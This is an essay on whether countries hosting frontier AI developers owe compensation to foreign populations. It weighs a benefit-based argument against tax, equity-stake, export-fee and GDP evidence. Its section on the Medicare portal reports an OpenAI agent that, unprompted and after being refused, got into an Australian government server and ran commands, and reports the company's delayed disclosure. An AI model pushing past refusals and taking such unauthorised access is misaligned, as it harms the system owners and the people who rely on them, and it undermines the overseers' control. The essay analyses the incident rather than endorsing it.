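# Do States That Host Frontier AI Developers Owe Compensation to Foreign Populations Because They Benefit?

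## The argument and what it claims

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and nearly all of them are headquartered in the United States or China. Some of the dangers fall on people in other countries. An AI agent (a program that pursues a task on its own, for example by running code or browsing websites) can break into a computer network abroad, and a criminal can use a model built in California to attack a hospital in Lagos. The people harmed have no vote in the country where the company operates and no say in how its government regulates the company.

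On one view, a host state owes compensation to the foreign populations who carry part of the risk from frontier AI, because it gains tax revenue, economic growth and strategic advantage from the industry. A *host state* here is the state where a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable systems, is based and regulated. International lawyers call this the "State of origin", while investment lawyers use "host state" for a country that receives foreign capital. The idea is older than AI. Philosophers who write about climate change have long disputed whether countries that grew rich on coal and oil owe money to the countries that suffer most from warming, and whether they owe it because they grew rich.

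In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers impose risks on people abroad.
2. The host state gains from the activity.
3. Whoever gains from a risk imposed on others owes them something.
4. So the host state owes foreign populations compensation.

Premise 3 is the argument's moral premise, and it is very broad as it stands. A nurse in Melbourne who saves an hour a day with ChatGPT also gains from the activity. So does Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in American technology companies. If gain alone creates a debt, the nurse and Norway owe compensation too, which few people will accept. A defender has to narrow the premise until it picks out the host state, perhaps by the size of the gain, or by adding that the host state could have made the activity safer and took the revenue anyway. Adding control is probably the most natural repair, but the debt then depends on control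 as well as benefit.

There is a smaller gap between premise 3, that the state owes foreigners something, and the conclusion, that it owes them compensation. A government could accept the premise and offer strict safety rules or early warning of incidents, but no money. Anyone arguing for money has to explain why those measures would not be enough.

Host states have two obvious replies. The first is that they do not profit, contrary to premise 2. The profit goes to the companies and their shareholders, while the government collects ordinary taxes, from which its spending on the industry must be subtracted. This is largely a factual reply, and good accounts could settle much of it. The second is that they only permit the activity. A state can make this reply while accepting premises 1 and 2, because it rejects premise 3, at least for anyone who merely allowed the activity, and accounts could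 not settle that disagreement. For example, a city that licenses a taxi firm and taxes its earnings does not owe damages to a pedestrian hit by one of the firm's drivers.

A government might also dispute premise 1. Foreign populations get cheap software and medical research from the same industry, and a risk may not be "imposed" on people if it comes with a larger benefit to them. This objection is more persuasive when applied to paying customers than to bystanders.

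### The host states in late 2026

The United States is the leading host of frontier AI developers, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All are private in the sense that no government controls them. China is second, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and others. Most of these are also private, but they have closer ties to the state. Government-backed funds have invested in some, including Zhipu, and companies generally must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public.

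A few other host states follow well behind. France has Mistral AI, whose investors include the public investment bank Bpifrance, and Canada has Cohere. In the United Arab Emirates, a government research body, the Technology Innovation Institute, builds the Falcon models. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its owner is in California, so Britain and the United States could each count as its host. These differences affect how a state can reply to the argument. A government that runs the laboratory cannot say that it only permits the work, whereas the American government can at least plausibly say so.

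### The Medicare portal

An incident from 2026 illustrates every part of the argument. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's universal health insurance programme, Medicare, ran a public website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers looked up aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased model internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had set an agent to research medical spending.

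Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning of 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States, it turned to the Medicare site and got in. It had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, with no account or password. It read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. (An Associated Press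 report puts the breach on 18 July, but OpenAI's own account also says June.)

Nobody had told the agent to do this. The site refused its requests, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters, according to Cyprus Mail. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) collects press reports that the agent also accessed three other systems that month.

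OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of past training and evaluation runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It sent an email at 2.42 am to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there found the message in a routine sweep almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the defence minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice.

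Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, after complaining to Altman by telephone about the delay. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the government had by then closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The government also set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which also promised support for the country's cyber defences. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

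The review produced 18 recommendations, and on 10 November the government accepted all of them without publishing the findings behind them. Albanese announced mandatory incident reporting and a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, both to be included in legislation the government plans to introduce in 2027. The recommendations are more tentative. Under them, the government should "consider" making reporting mandatory, and departments should explore criminal law options, including an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. None of this applies to OpenAI's part in what happened in June. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Head Topics says the agent broke no current law. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk,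 took a different view when the news broke, urging governments to enforce existing criminal laws against unauthorised intrusion.

All of this was between the Australian government and OpenAI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, and its *Terms of Reference* cover the obligations of AI firms and the adequacy of existing offences, liabilities and penalties. They mention neither the United States government nor compensation. The public record up to the start of December 2026 shows no sign that anyone asked the United States government, as opposed to OpenAI, to answer for the breach or pay for it.

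Australia's silence is weak evidence about whether the American government owed it anything. A private approach could have gone unreported, and the Australian government had reasons not to make a public one. It was already at odds with Washington over its social media ban for under-16s, and it wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes. Or it may not have occurred to any official that the American government owed Australia anything.

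The proven loss was small. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, and Albanese described the incident as minor in terms of personal privacy. The case is useful for understanding the structure of the claim but not for estimating its size.

### Benefit and the other grounds

If Australia had asked the United States to pay, it could have given four different reasons. They are easy to confuse because here they all support a claim against the same country.

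It could have claimed that the United States caused the breach. This is the hardest claim to establish, because OpenAI ran the agent and no American official is known to have been involved. Lawyers would ask about attribution, the test for whether someone's conduct counts as the state's own.

The argument could have been that the United States was at fault, but it would then have to identify something Washington should have done and did not do. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying a victim was at their discretion. A critic could say that a careful host state would have removed that discretion. This kind of duty is known in law as due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures to stop activity on its territory from seriously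 harming other states. Australia would have trouble showing that the harm here was serious.

The United States can best afford to pay, but the argument does not rest on that fact, which has little to do with AI. The same reason would apply nearly as well to Switzerland, which hosts none of the leading developers.

Australia could also have argued that the United States owes compensation because it benefits. Much of this argument's appeal is that it does not depend on who acted, who was careless or who is rich. Australia would have to show that the United States gained and connect that gain to the risk, but it would not have to prove a lapse in American regulation, which is difficult to do from outside, particularly when a company is testing an unreleased model internally. Albanese said he assumed that there were commercial reasons for the agent's research. OpenAI describes the work as training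 and evaluation. If so, the gain was perhaps a slightly better model, and a fraction of its value may one day reach the US Treasury as tax.

Fault and benefit are separate grounds for compensation, and either can exist without the other. Suppose Washington had supervised OpenAI impeccably, the breach had happened anyway, and the industry brought the government billions a year. The government would then have benefited without being at fault. The reverse would be true if it had supervised carelessly and the industry cost it more in subsidies than it returned. Anyone who thinks Australia still has a claim in the first case believes premise 3 or something close to it. Anyone who loses sympathy for Australia in that case was relying on fault all along, and should probably argue about regulation instead of tax revenue.

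### Three kinds of payment

The word "compensation" in the conclusion can mean three different things, with very different sums attached.

*Compensation for harm* is payment after a loss, in an amount set by the size of the loss. A builder who drops a brick through a neighbour's skylight pays the $600 it takes to replace it. If the brick lands harmlessly on the lawn, the builder owes nothing.

*Payment for risk* is payment for living with a danger, whether or not a loss follows. For example, a quarry that blasts near a village might pay each household $100 a year because a rock could come through the roof, even in years when none does.

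*Disgorgement* means giving up a gain, where the amount paid equals the gain, not the victim's loss. Suppose a haulage firm drives its lorries across a farmer's empty field without asking and saves $900 in fuel. Under disgorgement, the firm gives the farmer the $900, even though the field is undamaged.

For the Medicare portal, compensation for harm would cover closing the site, moving the data and some overnight work by security staff. Australia has published no figure for these costs. A court might well reduce the compensation because the portal was poorly defended; Marles himself said the data was not behind "a particularly high fence".

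Payment for risk could be much larger, because it would reflect what agents of this kind might have reached in other circumstances. Albanese likewise said that the implications could be more serious in other areas. But nobody has a good estimate of how often agents get into outside systems or how bad the worst cases would be, and Australia would be one of many claimants. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents of this kind involving their agents.

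Disgorgement would start from what the American government gained from the activity. That gain is close to nothing for one agent on one research task but could be large for the whole industry, so the amount depends heavily on which activity one counts.

An argument from benefit fits disgorgement best, because the benefit both creates the debt and sets its size. It fits payment for risk fairly well, because premise 3 is about risk and applies even if no loss occurs. It fits compensation for harm least well. Suppose a host state collects $1 million in tax from a developer whose agent then does $1 billion of damage abroad. If the state owes only because it gained, it is hard to see why it should owe more than $1 million, and the victims would have to seek the rest elsewhere.

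## Taxes, ownership stakes and fees: does the state itself profit?

Disgorgement is measured by a party's gain, and host states can deny that they have gained anything. They can argue that they tax AI companies like other businesses and spend the money on courts, roads and schools. The United States spent about $1.8 trillion more than it collected in fiscal 2025, which does not look like profit. On this view, anyone with a claim should pursue the companies and their shareholders.

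A state can still benefit from revenue that it spends. Suppose a village collects $50,000 a year in bridge tolls and spends all of it on its school. The village makes no profit in an accountant's sense, but it has a school that drivers paid for. Boatmen hit by stones falling from the bridge would not care that the toll account balances. A state benefits from an industry if its government and residents are better off because the industry is there, after subtracting what the industry costs the public. The reply that the state does not profit would be much stronger if the tolls only just covered the bridge's upkeep.

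A government can receive money from the AI industry through taxes, shares in companies and fees for government permission. Taxes are the largest of these and the hardest to interpret, because tax law gives the treasury part of a company's profit but also makes it bear part of the company's costs.

### The treasury as silent partner

For about eighty years, economists have described a profits tax as a kind of part-ownership. Domar and Musgrave (1944), in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, compared a tax that lets investors deduct their losses with one that does not. They wrote that by taxing an investor's income, "the Treasury appoints itself as his partner". It always shares in his gains, but its share in his losses depends on whether he has other income to set them against.

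The MIT economist E. Cary Brown took the idea further in 1948. He considered expensing, which lets a firm deduct the whole cost of a machine in the year it buys it, instead of deducting part of the cost each year as the machine wears out. Morrow (2017), in *Government as Investor*, quotes Brown's conclusion that the government "would literally be a partner" in the investment. Morrow treats the tax that the firm saves in the year of purchase as equivalent to capital that the government puts in.

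The federal corporate tax rate is 21%. Suppose Google spends $100 billion on chips and servers and deducts the full amount from that year's profits on its other business. This cuts its tax bill by $21 billion, so Google bears $79 billion of the cost and the treasury bears $21 billion. Google later owes 21% of everything the equipment earns, because it has already deducted the purchase cost. For simplicity, suppose all the earnings arrive one year later and investors expect 8% a year from a project this risky.

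| Earnings from the equipment | Treasury receives, having put in $21bn | Google keeps, having put in $79bn | Return to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40bn | $8.4bn | $31.6bn | −60% |
| $108bn | $22.7bn | $85.3bn | +8% |
| $200bn | $42bn | $158bn | +100% |

The treasury and the company do equally well or badly in every row, in proportion to what they put in.

In the middle row, the government collects $22.7 billion in tax, but it put in $21 billion a year earlier. The remaining $1.7 billion is the normal return on a risky investment. *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law* (Gale, Looney and Patel, 2026) explains that a tax with immediate deduction generally exempts the normal return on an investment and falls only on returns above it, which economists call rents. Basing a host state's debt on its gross receipts would therefore greatly overstate its gain. A treasury that can borrow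 at 4% would still come out about $0.8 billion ahead in the middle row, but that compensates it for the risk of ending up in the top row.

The bottom row shows a real gain. Frontier AI may well produce rents of this kind, because few companies can build the best models or chips. The US corporate tax has shifted towards taxing mainly rents, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The Case for Corporate Tax*. If AI is as profitable as its investors hope, the US Treasury will collect a good part of the excess profit.

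Economists and tax lawyers have disagreed about whether a treasury gains from its share of risky returns. The economist Gordon argued that a corporate income tax takes away some of an investor's expected return and some of the uncertainty, and that these effects largely offset each other. Much of the later legal literature goes further, holding that investors respond by making larger risky investments until their after-tax position is what it would have been without the tax. Brooks (2013), in *Taxation, Risk, and Portfolio Choice*, argues instead that investors who are poorer after tax and particularly dislike losses will not increase their investments that far, so the tax does collect something from risk-taking. His view seems more realistic here, and it implies a modest gain for the treasury even before counting any rents.

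Morrow uses a rule of American partnership law as an analogy for the government's stake in business. Under the Uniform Partnership Act, a model law for the states, anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is presumed to be a partner, and the Act's definition of a "person" includes governments. Partners are ordinarily liable for the partnership's debts, so a critic might cite the rule to argue that the state shares responsibility for a business as well as its returns. But Morrow limits the analogy, because through expensing the government becomes a co-investor in particular assets, not in the whole enterprise. Taken literally, the rule would also make the treasury liable for the debts of every business whose profits it taxes.

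The treasury also has unusually little power for a partner. Beylin (2010), in *Tax Authority as Regulator and Equity Holder*, notes that it cannot vote for directors or sell its interest to a tougher owner, and that directors owe it none of the duties they owe shareholders. It protects itself by requiring a payment, which he compares to a mandatory dividend, and Congress can change the terms. So the silent-partner model helps measure what a host state gains, but it is little help in deciding who should answer for the harm.

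### When the developer loses money

The example depends on Google having other profits, and current law is generous to companies in that position. Gale and colleagues report that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made immediate deduction permanent for machinery and equipment, restored it for research done in the United States, and allowed it temporarily for some structures. Chips and servers count as equipment. The temporary rule is meant for factories, so a company generally still deducts the shell of a data centre over 39 years, but the shell is a small part of the cost.

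The law is less generous about losses. A company with no profit to deduct from gets no payment from the treasury. Under rules from the 2017 tax act, which the 2025 law left in place, it can carry a loss forward indefinitely, but without interest. It cannot carry the loss back to earlier, profitable years, and in any later year old losses can cancel at most 80% of its taxable income.

These rules matter for the specialist developers. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, August 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both appeared to have struggled over time to turn a profit, taking in tens of billions in revenue but spending far more on computers and electricity.

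In Google's place, such a developer would spend $100 billion and, with no other income, save no tax at the start. If the project brings in $200 billion five years later, the developer deducts its old loss and pays 21% of the remaining $100 billion, which is $21 billion. Google, with the same project, would save $21 billion at the start and pay $42 billion at the end. The treasury nets $21 billion either way, but with Google it has $21 billion tied up in the project for five years. At 8% a year, that money would have grown to about $31 billion, so the treasury is ahead by roughly $11 billion on Google and by the full $21 billion on the developer, where it put nothing in.

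If the project fails and brings in only $40 billion, the 80% limit leaves $8 billion taxable, and the developer owes $1.7 billion on a venture that lost $60 billion. In practice, it would probably have other costs that year and owe nothing. If Google had run the project, the treasury would have borne $12.6 billion of the loss. The government thus shares more fully in a young developer's gains than in its losses, as Domar and Musgrave's distinction implies. Auerbach (1983) similarly noted that companies with different earnings histories face different incentives to invest because the United States pays no refunds for losses.

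Host states therefore cannot always claim to have paid their share of the cost. The claim holds for Google and Meta, which have profits to deduct their spending from, but it mostly fails for what a developer itself spends in its loss-making years. However, developers rent much of their computing power, and a profitable cloud company that buys the chips deducts their cost at once, so the treasury still contributes indirectly.

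Borrowing, by contrast, lowers the treasury's return. A company can deduct both the equipment and most of the interest on the loan that paid for it, which exempts the same return from tax twice. If Google had borrowed the $79 billion in the middle row of the table at 6%, the interest would be $4.7 billion, and deducting it would cost the treasury another $1 billion, cutting its return from 8% to about 3%. The law caps interest deductions at a share of earnings, but the 2025 act loosened the cap. Gale and colleagues cite Congressional Research Service estimates that the effective tax rate on debt-financed equipment is now well below zero, which means the treasury subsidizes those investments.

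China subsidises research through its tax system more directly. A company that qualifies as a high-technology enterprise pays 15% corporate income tax instead of the standard 25%, and it may deduct twice what it spends on research. Once the company is profitable, the state therefore bears 30% of its research costs and takes 15% of what the research earns.

### What the treasuries have collected

Federal corporate tax receipts fell from about $530 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $452 billion in fiscal 2025 despite the AI boom, partly because companies deducted more investment up front. Gale and colleagues show that, over a longer period, receipts stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy while corporate profits rose, which they link to companies booking profits in low-tax countries.

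Meta, a large buyer of AI equipment, told investors with its third-quarter 2025 results to expect significantly lower federal cash tax payments for the rest of that year and future years because of the new law. By contrast, Nvidia, which designs the chips and has no factories to deduct, recorded $11.1 billion of income tax on a pre-tax profit of $84 billion in the year to January 2025, about 13%.

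An estimate of the tax the state gains from Nvidia's sales should also count the deductions its customers take. When Microsoft buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia adds the sale to its income and Microsoft deducts the same sum. If Nvidia passes $2.5 billion of the price to manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, its taxable profit rises by $7.5 billion while Microsoft's falls by $10 billion. US corporate tax revenue for that year falls by about half a billion dollars. The treasury recovers the money later if the chips earn enough.

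Taxes on individuals bring in money sooner. AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, which are taxed as salary once the employee fully owns them. An engineer at Nvidia who receives $1 million this way can owe up to $370,000 in federal income tax. Nvidia deducts the $1 million and saves $210,000, so the treasury gains up to $160,000 overall. A loss-making developer can't use the deduction until it has taxable profits, so for now the treasury keeps the full $370,000. Investors who sell shares at a gain also pay tax.

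Tax receipts from AI show up most clearly in California, which taxes income at rates of up to 13.3%. In November 2025 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers on the budget, reported that income tax collections were running well ahead of expectations. It attributed much of the strength to enthusiasm for AI, which had raised share prices and pay in the technology industry. It still forecast a deficit of nearly $18 billion for 2026–27, because the state constitution commits much of any extra revenue to schools and reserves. The AI boom has therefore given California better-funded schools but no surplus. The office also warned that the stock market looked overheated, and these receipts fall quickly when share prices do.

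States and towns give up some of the taxes the industry would otherwise pay. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) find in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that data centres can bring meaningful tax revenue but few lasting jobs, and that secretive negotiations tend to set states and localities against each other. New Jersey has offered AI companies up to $250 million each in tax credits that they can sell, in return for investments of similar size in the state's technology sector. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, and the state legislature's auditors valued the exemption at $928 million in fiscal 2023.

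Subtracting the whole $928 million would understate the host state's gain, because Virginia would not have collected some of that sales tax without the exemption. In 2019 the same auditors estimated that about 90% of the investment by exempted companies would not have come to Virginia without it. But much of that investment would presumably have gone to other states, such as Ohio or Texas. For the United States as a whole, then, a large part of the exemption subsidizes companies that would have built somewhere in the country anyway.

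The same correction applies to income tax. An engineer who leaves a bank for OpenAI was already paying tax, so only the increase in that tax is a benefit from AI. American public finances still very probably gain from the industry, but the gain is much smaller than the gross receipts. Most of it currently seems to come from chip profits and technology workers' pay, rather than from the profits of the companies whose models create the risk.

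### The minimum-tax arrangement of January 2026

Governments also bargain over which of them may tax a multinational's profits. Since 2024 many countries have applied a global minimum tax that they negotiated through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It is meant to make multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a country taxes those profits at a lower rate, it may collect the shortfall itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's country may collect the shortfall, and if that country does not either, other countries where the group operates may divide it.

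Under this last rule, Germany or Australia could in principle have collected tax because an American company paid too little on profits it earned in the United States. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement, which exempts groups with an American parent from both rules for collecting another country's shortfall. They justified the exemption by pointing to the United States' own minimum taxes. Each country can still top up the tax on profits that American companies book there, so Ireland keeps its 15% on Google's Irish subsidiaries.

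The exemption matters where the American rate falls below 15%. After the 2025 law, profit that a company earns in the United States from serving foreign customers is taxed at a federal rate of about 14%. If OpenAI one day made $10 billion at home from subscribers abroad and had no other income, it would owe the American treasury about $1.4 billion. OpenAI would keep the $100 million difference between that and a 15% tax, which other governments might have shared under the old rules. For a real company the shortfall could be smaller or nil, because the minimum tax is based on the average rate on all its profits in a country.

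The deal therefore leaves the United States as the only country that can tax the income American companies book there, and free to tax it lightly. The American government had threatened retaliatory taxes in 2025 and dropped them as part of the deal. The sums for any one developer are small, but the deal is still some evidence that the government does more than collect its ordinary taxes.

Foreign governments can collect some tax on AI. Australia, for example, charges a 10% goods and services tax on digital subscriptions that Australians buy from abroad. As long as OpenAI makes losses, Australia may well collect more from an Australian's ChatGPT subscription than the United States collects in corporate tax on the same sale. This is a problem for the view that tax receipts alone determine which state owes compensation.

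### Shares in companies

A government that owns shares in a company profits in the ordinary sense, through dividends and rising share prices, so it cannot say that it only charges for public services. The American government now owns shares in many companies, though apparently not in those that build frontier models.

The main example is the US government's passive stake in Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to convert $8.9 billion of funding that it had awarded Intel but not yet paid into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The stake's value had risen to $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, a gain of $27 billion on paper. Under the original plan the government would have paid the same money as grants and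 received no shares, so compared with that plan it was ahead by the whole $36 billion.

Intel makes chips, so it has only a weak link to a risk that an AI agent creates in Australia, and the US government's other deals have an even weaker one. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* puts the government's total commitments at about $10 billion, most of it in Intel. The other deals it lists include a rare-earth magnet maker, a steel company and lithium and mineral exploration firms. The count of 41 comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the policy. The title overstates what the government holds, because Cato counted 15 deals that had closed, four that had closed in part and 22 that had only been announced. Even a closed deal may give the government only a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later.

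President Trump has talked about extending the policy to Nvidia, but he had not raised the idea with the company when Semafor reported it. It is unclear how the government would acquire a stake, because Nvidia has received no grants like Intel's that could be converted into shares. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

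An ownership stake in the developers would matter much more to the argument. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported in June that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for over a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, which would place them in a fund whose returns could go to American households. Trump described a concept in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". This is nearly Domar and Musgrave's phrase, except that this partner would hold real shares. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that Altman's figure was 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy that AI companies would pay in shares.

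These percentages come on top of tax. A government that takes 21% of profit as tax and is entitled to 5% of the rest through its shares receives about 25% of pre-tax profit. With half the shares, it would receive about 60%. Shares also have value before a company makes any profit. Zuckerman thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could each go public at more than $1 trillion, and a 5% stake in a $1 trillion company is worth $50 billion. A treasury that received those shares as a donation could not argue that it had already paid for its return.

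Zuckerman doubts that the money would appear. He notes that Norway built its fund from oil revenue, whereas the United States runs a deficit, so economists on the left and right expect it to borrow for any such fund. That objection is weaker if the companies give the shares away. He also suspects that the companies want something in return, perhaps protection from regulation and competition. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, makes a similar complaint about the existing deals, comparing the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. If a safety regulator delayed a model and OpenAI's shares fell by a fifth, a 5% stake worth $50 billion would lose $10 billion. The government would then gain from the risk and have a financial reason not to reduce it.

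Sanders justified the levy by arguing that AI companies built their systems from the work of creators. As Zuckerman notes, those creators are spread around the world, but the proceeds would go to Americans. This raises the question of whether a fund should pay foreigners too, which Sanders's proposal does not answer. That question concerns the form of payment and is discussed later.

As of December 2026 the American plans remain proposals, but other governments already hold stakes in AI developers. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns shares in OpenAI, and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February. Neither Abu Dhabi nor Singapore hosts the company it invested in. If states owed compensation because they earned income from ownership, the Australian government would have had a better claim against Abu Dhabi than against Washington after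 OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

China's government has gone further than Washington in taking stakes in its own AI industry. In March 2025 alone, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu led funding rounds worth about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) in Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave those holdings a market price. Earlier, a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board, clearly for influence rather than dividends.

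Not all Chinese AI is state-funded. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. A city that invests in Zhipu may not make money, since Zhipu has lost a great deal. The city might also say it invested to attract jobs, as an American state does when it exempts a data centre from tax. Still, a public investor has chosen to buy a claim on the developer's profits and sometimes a say in its decisions. The argument from benefit therefore fits Zhipu's public shareholders better than it fits a government that only taxes developers.

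### A cut of chip sales to China

The United States has also tried charging companies for permission to export. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in exchange for export licences. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% import tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to buyers elsewhere.

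The available accounts show little sign that the state has received any money. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to Chinese customers, and it left sales of data-centre chips to China out of its forecast. The state's quarter share of that revenue was therefore also zero, so there would be no gain here to recover through a claim for disgorgement.

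The fee is still the most direct link between gain and risk in this account. The United States had restricted these sales because it considered them dangerous, and it then offered to allow some of them in return for a share of the price. If the sales had gone ahead in volume, the income would have been a payment for accepting a risk, some of which would fall on people in third countries, and the US government could hardly have called it an ordinary tax that happened to fall on AI.

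### Tax as the price of public services

The defence is strongest for ordinary taxes. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1927 that taxes "are what we pay for civilized society." A developer uses courts, patents, airports, publicly trained engineers and a stable currency, all of which the state provides. If the tax only covers what the developer costs the public, the government is like an electricity company that earns income by selling power to a factory but is not a partner in the business.

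Taxes do not follow services closely enough to make this true of any one company. Google's tax bill depends on its profit, and a developer making losses can use the same courts and roads while paying almost no corporate tax. The comparison could still hold for the industry as a whole, since data centres burden the electricity grid and governments spend money on supervising developers and repairing the damage when models go wrong. A host state is entitled to subtract these costs from its revenue. Whether anything is left is a question of fact, and the California receipts suggest that at least one government comes out ahead.

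In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel reject the everyday assumption beneath this whole discussion, that people own their pre-tax income and the government then takes some of it. They argue that contracts, companies and patents exist because governments create and enforce them, and that governments need taxes to do so, so without taxes there would be no market in which to earn the income. They conclude that pre-tax income has no moral standing of its own, and that people should judge the system of property and tax as a whole.

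This helps the host state in one way. If Google never had a prior moral claim to all of its profit, the 21% tax is one of the rules that determine who owns what, like contract law, rather than a cut the state takes from someone else's risky business. The same rules apply to companies that sell software, bread or shoes.

But the same reasoning weakens the claim that the profit went to the companies and not to the state. If the law determines how much Google keeps, that amount is also the result of a public decision. Congress chose to let companies deduct the full cost of their chips immediately, and Virginia chose not to tax its data centres. Murphy and Nagel were writing about justice within a society, not about what one country owes another, and their argument does not make a government liable for a company's conduct. Someone who accepts it, however, should not be persuaded by an official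 who says the money belongs to Nvidia's shareholders.

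## Economic growth and strategic advantage

A host state gains more than tax revenue. An AI industry can raise the country's output, make its residents richer, and give its government power over other governments. Tax revenue is part of the gain in output, so adding the two would count the tax twice. If the industry raises American output by $100 and the treasury collects $25 of it, the country has gained $100, not $125.

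### What the boom has added to American output

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). This widely quoted figure is a much weaker measure of what the United States gained than it seems.

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from what it spends. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. American GDP mostly records the $500 difference. Much of the equipment in data centres is also imported. If Microsoft buys $1 million of servers built in Taiwan, the accounts add $1 million of investment and subtract $1 million of imports, so the purchase does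 not change GDP.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, tried to make this correction. They are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, writing in their own name. They added up the growth that came from software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth:

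| Quarter | Before imports | Net imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

Imports offset four-fifths of the apparent boost in the first of these quarters and less than two-fifths in the second. Companies buy servers unevenly through the year, so no single quarter is a good guide. The categories are also rough. The power figure, for instance, includes grid work for ordinary factories.

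Estimates of how much AI investment added to US growth in 2025 are small. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put it at "basically zero" (TechRadar, *'Basically zero'*). The analyst Joseph Politano attributed 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2% growth to it (Tom's Hardware). Capital Economics, a research firm, estimated about 0.3 points and expects roughly the same for 2026 (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*). The economy then grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that AI investment and AI-related imports were about equal in that quarter too, so they nearly cancelled out (Econbrowser, 2026, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*).

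The highest recent estimate is by James Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, he finds that technology investment made up 44% of growth in the year to mid-2026, or 36% after subtracting net imports. He counts all software and computers, including ordinary office computers, and assumes that AI explains most of the increase. He does not consider what would have happened without the boom.

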